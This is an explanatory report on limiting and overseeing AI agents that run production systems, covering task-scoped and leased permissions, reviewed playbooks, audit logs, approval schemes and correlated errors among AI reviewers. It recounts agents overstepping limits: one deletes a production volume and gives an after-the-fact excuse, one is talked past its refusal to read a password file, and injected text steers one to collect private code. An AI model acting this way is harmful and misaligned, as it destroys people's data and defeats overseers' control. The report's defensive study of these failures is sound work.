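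The assumption was never entirely safe. It failed with Google's disk-erasing bug, and a thief who has the key doesn't need to run the script. With an agent, it fails in ordinary use, because the agent can make any request the account permits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of an agent that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs only two read-only tools, but one common type of key gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. A fixed script with the same key would still only read the issues. Before giving an agent an account, a company should ask what a thief could do with it, since an agent with a bad plan could do the same things.

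The agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for the missing limit. In Okta's tests, the agent reliably refused to read the server's password file. But when testers asked it to analyse a map of a program's memory, which sounded like normal forensic work, it agreed after a few attempts. A policy in the server's operating system blocked the command. Okta sells the product that enforces that policy, and a demonstration with one agent can't show how often agents can be persuaded. It does show why a company would want a limit that works whether or not someone has persuaded the agent.

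### Permissions computed from the task

If code no longer limits what an account does, the account's permissions have to be much narrower than a role's. Companies settled on roles because changing an employee's permissions for every task would take too much staff time. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so a small program can read it and choose the permissions in a fraction of a second.

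The design grants a permission only if it passes three checks. A ceiling lists the permissions each department may ever have. A classifier, which is a language model trained to sort text, predicts which permissions the task needs. Fixed rules forbid certain combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to the web, except in departments whose work requires both.

Noyan tested the design on 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments, using 500 to train the classifier and 100 to test it. Each of the 15 permissions was weighted by risk. Four had a weight of 3, eight had 2 and three had 1, so an agent with all of them scored 4×3 + 8×2 + 3×1 = 31. The main measure was how much each arrangement reduced this score.

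| Checks in use | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks left without a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

Noyan attributes the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% to the use of roles. The gap is real, but the comparison makes the design look better than it is in two ways. It starts from an agent with every permission in the company, and it counts removing permissions that the task needed as an improvement. The classifier removed 78.3% of what was left under the department ceiling, a starting point closer to what a careful company does now. It also raised the share of tasks that would fail or need human help from 2% to 23%.

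Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were necessary, should be at least 0.90. No version met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission at its standard setting, but its precision was 0.842. Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to overly broad permissions. "Read the database" covers both a harmless lookup and a confidential file, so no classifier can allow one and block the other.

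With the trained classifier on, the rules against combinations had no effect. With it off, they cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan suggests applying the rules when the agent tries to use the second half of a forbidden pair, but hasn't tested this.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker had tampered with the task description. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may have learned patterns specific to them.

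The design would need changes for jobs that exceed everyone's access. A department ceiling based on what employees may do would block the 900-site job, so the company would have to approve a separate ceiling for it. The 15 permissions cover kinds of operation, such as reading a database, but don't distinguish between databases, and this job needs the same operation at 900 sites. A task's wording may also give a classifier little information about the work involved, as in "Find out why site 612 is slow."

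### Permissions that expand and shrink

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an October 2026 proposal, lets an agent's permissions change during a task. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily lease more within limits set by its owner. Each lease expires automatically. An absolute ceiling forbids some operations and some combinations. In the paper's main example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The session counts as having touched sensitive data even after the agent gives up permission to read it, because the data may still be in the model's context.

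Borrowing uses up a budget. The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum covers every permission the agent has borrowed. The weight w reflects the power of each permission, for example 1 to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The factor s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. If the combination has three parts, s is 1.5 when the session contains one and 3 when it contains two, and the system refuses the third regardless of the remaining budget. The agent can see how much budget each permission uses while it plans, and can return a permission early to save budget.

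In a simulated example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. An agent fixing a failed build borrows permission to read the code, adds permission to write once it has found the fault, and returns both when it has finished. This uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. In another example, a hostile message contains instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget is too low for a ninth, but the ceiling blocks it from publishing the code.

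With the same settings, the agent would run short of budget after about 40 of the 900 sites, because h rises with each request. This assumes that removal counts as writing, that the agent borrows one site at a time for one minute each, and that s stays at 1. If h also stayed at 1, the agent would use 3 units a minute, less than the refill, and could finish in 15 hours. Borrowing all 900 sites at once would use 2,700 units a minute, which the budget couldn't support, so the scheme rightly favours borrowing them one at a time. But the formula treats steady bulk work the same as a suspicious burst of requests. When the budget runs short, the decision goes to the owner, which may be reasonable for a job this size. The owner could instead define a single permission for all 900 sites, but that would bring back the broad grant the scheme was meant to avoid.

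The budget limits how much extra permission an agent can hold and for how long, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't limit harm. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds. The paper recommends banning irreversible actions or requiring separate approval for each one. It reports no experiments, and it is unclear whether agents would respond to the costs they see.

Its guarantees also depend on all access to the company's systems going through the service that issues permissions. A forgotten key in a file can be used to bypass both that service and Noyan's classifier. Finding and cancelling stored keys therefore comes before any more sophisticated scheme.

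### What the log has to record

When something goes wrong on site 612, investigators need to know which program did it and on whose authority. Microsoft wants logs to contain the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time, any user the agent was acting for, and an identifier that links a request across systems. Logs for a job with more access than any one person has need a few more fields.

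| What to record | For the change to site 612 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The engineer who started the job, or the schedule that did | Separates a request from an agent's own initiative |
| Which agent and model version | Removal agent 7, with the exact model release | Shows whether a fault began with a model update |
| Which credential | The number of the certificate, never the secret itself | Tells staff what to cancel |
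| Who approved, and what | The approvers and the version of the plan they saw | Shows where the authority came from |

The approval matters more here than in ordinary delegation, because the name of the engineer who started the job shows who wanted the work but not who could authorise it.

Okta's demonstration produced seven linked log entries, from the analyst's login to the agent's arrival on the server, and every entry includes the analyst's identity. Okta argues that this works best when one company supplies both the login system and the access system, as Okta does. Joining records from two suppliers takes more effort, though a shared identifier of the kind Microsoft recommends would make it much easier.

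Much of this disappears when agents share an account. If 18 agents use one login and one of them starts damaging sites, the log shows the same name for all 18, and cancelling the login also stops the 17 that were working properly. If an agent uses a person's key instead, the log records its actions as hers. She may be blamed for something she never saw, or may blame the agent for something she did herself. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system accepted the deletion request from PocketOS's agent just as it would have accepted one from an ordinary script, because the agent presented the same kind of key.

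An agent's explanation can't fill the gap. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but a language model produces such an answer after the event, and it may not match what led to the action. The request itself is firmer evidence. Bengio and colleagues recommend recording each tool call with its inputs and results, along with the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected, in logs that reveal tampering. The removal agent's account should not have permission to edit these logs.

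### Official guidance on agent identity

Official bodies broadly agree on the direction, though much of their work on agent identity is unfinished. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked for views on a possible demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the premise is that a company's identity system should recognise each agent, so that none runs as anonymous automation on shared credentials.

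The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), leaves open whether the work should take the form of a demonstration. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from attackers. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October as part of a NIST series on identity for agents.

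Bengio and colleagues survey other countries' efforts. Singapore's framework for agents calls for identity management that tracks each agent and establishes who is accountable for it. China's internet regulator wants a central register where anyone checking an agent can look up its developer and declared capabilities, and a Chinese standards committee is drafting rules for agent identifiers and credentials. China's industry ministry advises companies not to let agents use administrator privileges. Most of this is advice, and Bengio and colleagues note that least privilege for agents is not yet an enforceable rule. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and an agent that maintains websites may not be one of them.

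The same report divides the work among the companies involved. Agent developers build the system that issues credentials, cloud platforms tie those credentials to the environment where the agent runs, and the company that uses the agent manages the account from creation to removal. The hosting company can buy the first two, but it has to manage the account itself because nobody outside the company knows when the agent has finished with the 900 sites.

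## Working only through reviewed tools and playbooks

An agent with its own account can still make any request that the account's permissions allow. A company can narrow this by giving the permissions to a separate program that carries out only a few operations. The removal agent would then have no access of its own to the 900 sites, and could only name a site and ask the program to remove the retired app from it. Engineers can read and test the program before anyone uses it, so the company doesn't have to trust its callers as much. Google developed this approach for its human engineers, and Microsoft has used it to control agents.

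### Google's Zero Touch Prod

Google's Zero Touch Prod rule allows three ways to change production. Automation can make the change, a person can make a change that software has checked in advance, or a person can use emergency access that leaves a record.

Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, calculate how the risk of a serious slip, such as shutting down the wrong cluster of machines, grows with the number of people who have access. If each of n engineers independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage is

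1 − 0.999^n

This is about 1.4% for one team of 14 engineers and about 75% for 100 such teams. The 0.1% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why a large company can't rely on each engineer being careful.

Google's engineers therefore reach production through safe proxies. A safe proxy is a program that stands between a caller and production systems and runs only the commands its policy allows. Google gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a job on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's machines. A proxy called the Tool Proxy handles the command as follows:

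1. The engineer types the usual command with a prefix that sends it to the proxy. Contacting the servers directly would not work, because outside emergencies they accept administrative commands only from the proxy.
2. The proxy logs the request and every check it performs.
3. It looks up its policy, which lets members of an administrators' group use this tool.
4. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from a second group, the administrators' leads.
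5. If a lead approves, the proxy runs the command and returns the output, with a code that shows whether it worked.

The sample policy allows any command that the Borg tool offers, with any parameters, as long as a lead approves. The proxy records the command and ensures that a second person reviews it, but the lead has to judge whether it is sensible. Google prefers narrower interfaces for teams that know in advance which commands they need. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a short script that accepts a new configuration file for a web server, checks it and restarts the server. An engineer or program that can reach the server only through this script can't use it to read other files or install a different program.

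The Tool Proxy passes on the caller's identity and never runs a request under its own role. This avoids the flaw in the Tymshare compiler, but it also means the proxy can't supply authority that nobody has granted. The company would still have to decide that the removal agent may run this command at all 900 sites, and write that into the policy.

### Temporary membership and reviewed code

Engineers sometimes need more than a proxy offers. Google's programs run under identities called production roles, and members of a role can read, change or delete all the data it owns. Google's description of its controls, last updated in June 2024, says the company is replacing permanent membership with eligibility. An eligible engineer gets the role's permissions only after she requests membership, gives a business reason and has another authorised person approve it. Her membership then typically lasts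 less than a day. Google reviews these grants partly to find operations that need a safer command, so that fewer people will need the role in future. The time limit suits people better than agents, because an agent can do damage in seconds, as PocketOS's did.

Proxies would also achieve little if an engineer could quietly change the software behind them. Google therefore uses a system called Binary Authorization for Borg to check that programs and their settings come from source code that a colleague has reviewed. Czapiński and Wolafka explain that without the proxies, an engineer acting alone could still shut down a reviewed program or return it to an older reviewed version with a known security flaw.

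Google doesn't apply all of these controls everywhere. Some services are still adopting them, and some experimental software runs without the review requirement. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still log in to machines with a second person's approval. Google also keeps an exception for emergencies in which it has locked itself out.

### What the 13% estimate means

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, the company set criteria for which outages were relevant, applied them to a sample of postmortems (written reviews of past failures), and extrapolated to the rest.

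The figure is therefore Google's judgement about what would have happened, not a comparison of outage rates before and after the change. Google published the figure without a sample size, criteria or margin of error. The talk describes the 13% as a share of outages "in scope", while Google's later book describes it as a share of all the outages Google evaluated. If the scope was narrow, the share of all outages would be smaller.

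The method also doesn't subtract outages that the new tools might cause. Google lists the proxy as a possible single point of failure and the proxy's policy as a possible source of errors. Czapiński and Wolafka say the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the tools, which is a good reason for a company of Google's size to adopt them too. But the estimate dates from 2019, when people and scripts made the changes, so it can't show how many outages the tools would prevent if agents called them.

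### How Google applies the idea to agents

Google's newer statements do cover agents. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues that the company announced in May 2026, describes an agent called AI Operator that responds to alerts. It investigates a fault and chooses a remedy, but it can't carry out the remedy itself, so a separate control system called Actus does.

AI Operator picks from a list of available remedies, such as moving traffic away from a failing group of machines. Actus turns the request into a plan and performs a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. It also checks that the plan relates to an open incident and doesn't clash with other work in progress. If the risk looks too high, Actus sends the plan to a human engineer, even if the agent would normally be allowed to act alone. After a remedy is applied, Actus checks whether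 it worked. Engineers can also pause every agent's changes at once with what Google calls a "Red Button".

Engineers still approve critical operations, while AI Operator handles minor incidents alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't give an error rate. They quantify improvements only for tools that help engineers investigate. One tool, which suggests a likely cause, cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Another, which assembles the relevant evidence on one screen, cut that time by roughly 44% for the incidents it supports.

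*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through a simulated outage in which an agent works with fixed tools and cannot write its own commands. The agent proposes restarting a service and the engineer agrees, but the restart fails. The agent then traces the fault to a recent configuration change and writes a correction for the engineer to review.

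In this example, Google uses "playbook" for the instructions that its system creates for the agent during the incident. Microsoft uses the word for a fixed sequence of operations that engineers write, test and approve in advance. Engineers can't review Google's kind of playbook before the incident, but they can review the tools it uses.

### Microsoft's agents and playbooks

Malik and colleagues describe a Microsoft network system in which agents diagnose faults and fixed playbooks make the sensitive changes. The system distinguishes four types of actor.

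| Actor | How it behaves | What it may change | Why Microsoft trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Uses judgement | Anything their permissions cover | Secure login and training |
| AI agent | May vary on the same input | Nothing by default | Authority delegated by a person |
| Service | Follows fixed code | Specified things | Code review |
| Playbook | Follows fixed steps | Specified things | Written and tested in advance |

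Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a network link keeps failing. The agent reads the network map and the state of the devices, and concludes that one device needs a new setting. The agent doesn't have permission to change the device, but it can call a playbook that has permission. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and agents cannot start the approval process.

Before each use of a tool, the system checks five layers of permissions. A refusal at any layer stops the request.

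| Layer | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Platform | The caller must belong to a particular security group |
| Tool | This agent may use the network map but not the gateway to the devices |
| Function | It may read a device's details but not update its configuration |
| Parameter | It may not name an environment that begins with "prod" |
| Execution context | It may act only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

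The playbook's separate identity is especially useful for jobs that need more access than any one person has. The intersection rule keeps the agent within its user's permissions, but the playbook has its own permissions. A playbook for removing the retired app could therefore have access to all 900 sites even though nobody who calls it does. The company would have given the extra access to code that its staff can read.

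A playbook could become a confused deputy, so it has to check both that the caller is a recognised agent and that each call belongs to a job the company has approved.

### Eight months of results

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes and 47 blocked attempts to gain extra privileges. They also report that the system wrongly refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day at the paper's figure of 450 daily agent operations. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average. These results suggest that detailed permissions needn't make agents slow or useless.

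However, all six authors work at Microsoft and were assessing their own system. It is also unclear how much activity the results cover, which matters because a record of no unauthorised writes means more if the agents were busy. According to the abstract, agents and playbooks process thousands of operations daily. Elsewhere the paper reports 450 agent operations a day, and 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook runs in "the measurement period". If that period was the full eight months, playbooks ran about six times a day. The figures might be compatible if each run contained hundreds of operations, but Malik and colleagues don't explain how they counted.

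The agents also have some write access. One table lists their access as read-only, but another includes permission to write to monitoring data and to corporate and software development systems, within their users' permissions and each tool's rules. Mistakes there are usually less dangerous than on network devices, but they can still do harm. Engineers and other agents use monitoring data to decide what needs repair, so a false entry could lead a playbook to "fix" a healthy device.

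An unauthorised write is also only one kind of bad change. A playbook that changes the wrong device with valid permission wouldn't count as one. A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), reports that Microsoft's system took unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. The system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month, so even a rate of 2% or 3% could mean hundreds of unnecessary changes a month. Other safeguards, such as checking that the network can manage without a device before touching it, kept these changes from visibly affecting customers.

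Two more limits matter for large maintenance jobs. The person who delegates to an agent must have an active session, so an agent that finds a fault overnight may have no authority to investigate it. The rules on parameters only match text patterns, so a ban on names that begin with "prod" will miss a production system whose name begins with "live".

### Does trust in the tool extend to the agent?

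People came to trust reviewed automation because it was predictable, and a playbook stays predictable when an agent calls it. But the review doesn't cover the agent's decision to call it, the inputs the agent chooses, or the timing. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, describes the resulting failure as the "wrong change at the wrong time".

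People have caused failures like this with approved tools too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes a February 2017 outage of S3, Amazon's storage service. An authorised employee was following an established playbook to remove a few servers from the billing system, but entered one input incorrectly. The command's designers had not allowed for that input, so the command ran as designed and removed a larger set of servers that two other parts of S3 needed. Both parts needed a full restart, and S3 took more than four hours to recover.

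An input can also cause harm long after people have stopped watching its effects. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains how the company deleted part of the cloud service it provided to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google's staff had followed the company's control procedures but left one field blank in an internal tool. The tool gave the service a fixed term of one year, after which Google's systems automatically deleted it. An agent might well leave the same field blank, and a check immediately afterwards would have found the service working normally.

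Companies can trust automation with more if they build tools that limit the harm from bad requests. After the S3 outage, AWS changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity. Both safeguards work regardless of why the caller made the mistake. The hosting company could likewise make its removal tool check that a site has the retired app and a recent backup before changing anything. A badly compiled list of sites from the agent would then be much less dangerous.

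Reviewed tools can prevent only the mistakes that a program can recognise. A tool can check that site 612 has a backup, but it may have no way to detect that the customer's busiest sale of the year starts tonight. Similarly, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that returning a program to an earlier version is usually safe but may not be while the service is receiving new settings. Some narrow tools also accept inputs that can give the sender much broader control. Barrett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can only send configuration files to a web server may still be able to take it over with a malicious file.

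The software that checks a change can also fail. An engineer at Facebook issued a command to assess the capacity of the company's main network, but it disconnected all the data centres and took down the entire service (Facebook, 2021). A tool was supposed to stop such commands, but a bug let this one through. Barrett and colleagues suggest building at least one check separately from the automation it controls. In their example, a server accepts a change only with a token from an independent program that limits the pace of the whole rollout. A bug in one program is then unlikely to affect the other.

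Companies disagree about whether tools should treat agents differently from people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want infrastructure tools to be unable to take down production on their own, whoever or whatever calls them. Meta (2026) argues that people and agents need different policies, because engineers have training, an understanding of the workplace and a sense of risk that agents largely lack. Meta's rules depend on who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. An agent may delete a table of test data but not one of employee records, and no agent may create new identities or increase its own privileges.

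The two approaches are compatible. A minimum capacity should apply to everyone, while a limit on unusual commands might reasonably be stricter for agents. Google also gives agents identities distinct from people's, partly so it can reserve some actions for people. Meta's approach depends more on such identities, which can get lost when an agent works through another system. If the removal playbook contacts a site under its own name, the site can't apply a rule about agents unless the playbook passes on who called it. Meta tests for this by having a hostile agent look for indirect routes to a forbidden action. It also practises recovering data, because it expects some of its controls to fail.

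### Failures that no playbook covers

A more practical objection is that engineers can't write a playbook for a failure they haven't imagined. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) acknowledges that no set of written procedures can list every variable in an incident and every possible solution. An agent could also help most with new failures, since a script can already handle familiar ones. If agents may only call playbooks, a company might lose much of the benefit of using agents.

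One reply is to leave new failures to people. Malik's companion paper describes a system that does this when an incident looks unfamiliar or an agent has little confidence in its diagnosis. The agent still collects evidence and suggests actions, which saves the engineer time. But the engineer has to be available and well practiced, and she gets less practice if agents handle all the routine incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues even call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work, which is hard to reconcile with leaving new failures to people. If the job needs more access than any one person has, the engineer who takes over may also lack the permissions to finish it.

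When no playbook fits, Google's proxies let an engineer run a debugging command once another authorised person has approved it. A company could let agents propose commands in the same way, but the approver would have to understand an unfamiliar command during an outage, perhaps with an agent proposing a new one every few seconds. Requiring approval is reasonable for a few commands, but it brings back the dependence on human judgement that playbooks were supposed to reduce.

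Microsoft has tried a more ambitious solution, in which agents discover remedies that later become playbooks. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes three stages. In the first, an agent investigates freely within set bounds but needs human approval before changing anything. A procedure can move to the second, hybrid stage after at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, if at least 90% of those runs used the same sequence of actions. The steps are then fixed, and a language model only interprets information. In the third stage, a fixed rule replaces the model. This can happen after at least 50 successful hybrid runs, if the model's classifications have been at least 99% consistent. The rule must also cover every input seen so far, pass the tests without the model, and pass a human review.

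After eight months, about 45% of runs followed only fixed steps, 30% were hybrid and 25% were led by an agent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70%, although the number of incidents roughly doubled. So agents can evidently help a company build up its stock of playbooks. But more than half of the runs still used a language model, in a system whose safety argument depends on fixed steps.

Past success is also weaker evidence than a review of all the possibilities. Even 50 successes in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6%. Those runs may not have included the input that causes trouble, and Malik acknowledges that a procedure could become fixed too early. Rare jobs are a bigger problem, because a company that removes an app from all its customers' sites once a year would need 50 years to collect 50 runs. It could count each site as a run, but success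 at 50 similar sites might be weak evidence about an unusual one.

A fixed playbook can also go back to using a language model. In one case, a software update changed the format of a device's output, and a fixed playbook could no longer read it. The system automatically returned the playbook to its hybrid form so that a model could interpret the new format, then made it fixed again after a series of clean runs. Repairs continued without an engineer stepping in. But Microsoft gives playbooks write access because their steps are fixed and tested, and Malik doesn't say whether a playbook loses any permissions when it starts using a model again. The cautious choice would be to require human approval for the playbook's changes until it is fixed again.

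Agents can also write playbooks. In *AI in SRE*, the article that announced Google's white paper, Malesevic and Heiser say that Google's agents continuously improve existing playbooks and can generate new ones from incidents. This would quickly fill gaps, but a playbook deserves trust only if someone has reviewed it properly. The white paper warns that line-by-line review can't keep up with four to ten times as much code, and that reviewers who attempt it get tired and approve whatever they see. Reviewers could easily do the same with playbooks written by agents.

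There is little independent evidence about how well any of these answers work. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to run computer services. Fourteen only gave advice, and six could investigate but not change anything. The other two could make changes within tight restrictions. One was tested in a user study and the other in interactive test environments, but neither had a controlled comparison of results in production. Keeping agents to restricted tools is therefore common practice, but nobody has shown by experiment how many outages it prevents or how much it slows repairs.

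For the 900 sites, the company can avoid part of the problem by having the playbook stop when it finds something unexpected. Suppose it succeeds on 870 sites and finds modified versions of the app on the other 30. Each of those 30 sites has an engineer with permission to change it, so the agent can send her its findings and let her finish the removal. No one needs to improvise with access to all 900 sites. This wouldn't work if removing the modified versions also required destroying an encryption key that only the control plane can reach. The retired app would then stay on those sites until the company had written and reviewed a new playbook for them.

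## Approval by a second person, and by a second AI

When no playbook fits, a company can let an agent propose an action and have someone else decide whether it runs, as Google does with its proxies for unusual commands. The approver only needs permission to approve the action, not access to the systems, so the method can work for jobs that need more access than any one person has. But it depends on the approver noticing the proposer's mistakes. People who answer dozens of requests a day often miss them, and a second AI may miss the same ones the first did.

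### What an approval has to specify

Separation of duties means that nobody may both propose and approve the same sensitive action. Companies usually enforce this through second-person approval, also called multi-party authorization, where the action runs only after another authorized person agrees. This gives little protection unless each approval covers one exact action, works only once, and expires.

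In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) ties each approval to an exact action with a digest, a short code computed from a file's contents. The system records a script's digest when it approves the script and recomputes it just before running the script. If the script has changed in between, the digests differ and the script doesn't run. Each approval also works only once, so permission to restart a server on Monday can't be used to restart it again on Friday. Jing added both rules after tests showed that the system needed them.

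Approvals should expire because circumstances change. Site 612 may have a fresh backup when an engineer approves the removal, but not a week later. Jing cites a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that proposes time limits on what agents may do.

When an agent does the work, it is less clear who counts as the proposer. If an engineer asks the removal agent for a change and then approves its plan, she may catch the agent's mistakes but probably not her own. A thief using her account could also approve his own request. The approver therefore has to be independent of both the agent and the person who asked it to act. Two agents shouldn't count as separate parties if they can approve each other's requests.

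A program outside the model should enforce these approval requirements. In a 2026 experiment, Jing found that approval enforced outside the model was far more reliable than telling the model to ask first.

Even a valid approval can go wrong if the approver sees only the command and not its effects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to migrate a database, or change how it stores its records. The command is the one the user requested, but it also deletes three tables. The automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allowed it. The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and show the approver what changed. In this case, the report showed that the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was reason enough to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, or roughly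 150 words, so a person could read one quickly. Building a faithful test copy of 900 live sites would be much harder.

### Why a second reviewer helps

An approver may know something the proposer doesn't, such as that a customer's big sale starts tonight. She may also catch the proposer's careless mistakes. She helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions, and a bad action goes ahead only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. More generally, let p be the share that each reviewer misses and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both miss is

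p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that the reviewers' misses are independent, and 1 means that they always miss the same actions. At 0.5, the chance that both miss an action is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second reviewer then catches a little under half of what the first one misses, instead of nine-tenths. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce the chance that both miss to 2.8%, about as much as halving each reviewer's miss rate would.

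People's errors aren't independent either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers from two universities separately wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Later research identified ambiguous specifications as an important source of shared faults. Similarly, if a company had retired two apps, two engineers who read "remove the retired app" could both choose the wrong one.

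### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues argue in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that second-person approval works only if the reviewers bring different context and make fairly uncorrelated errors. Two agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same hostile text may fool both. They therefore advise companies not to use agents reviewing agents as a main safeguard, and prefer human review, limits enforced by hardware, and formal verification (mathematical proof that software has a certain property). Some of them work for companies that sell testing or oversight of AI, but measurements by other researchers support their premise.

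*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't quite the same as ρ.

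Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The formula above gives almost the same result, 7.4 times, for that correlation and an 8% error rate.

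Using models from different companies made little difference. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation was 0.07 when Hossain and colleagues paired one of the leading models with a much weaker one. With the formula adjusted for unequal error rates, both models in such a pair would be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, slightly less than the 5.5% for two leading models. However, the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time, so they would block many harmless actions if used as approvers. Two weaker models would both be wrong in about 16% of cases. The leading models are therefore still better reviewers, even though they share more of their errors.

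Copies of a single model are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 within single-model juries. Increasing one jury from one vote to five raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

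*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The table applies the formula to these correlations, assuming that each reviewer alone would miss 10% of bad actions.

| Reviewers | Correlation of errors | Bad actions that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1% |
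| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–3.7% |
| Nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Three older models, forecasting | 0.77 | 7.9% |
| Copies of one model | 0.66–0.97 | 6.9–9.7% |

None of these tasks involved approving changes to live systems, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to real review, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found more, but still only 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

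### Approval fatigue

Human reviewers' errors may be more independent than a second AI's, but only if the reviewers read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests.

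Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic ran a more direct test, in which a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the test replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

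Anthropic sells the automatic check it compared with the testers. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer responsible for customers' sites. Other studies had less extreme results but also suggest that people approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, with some overlap, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

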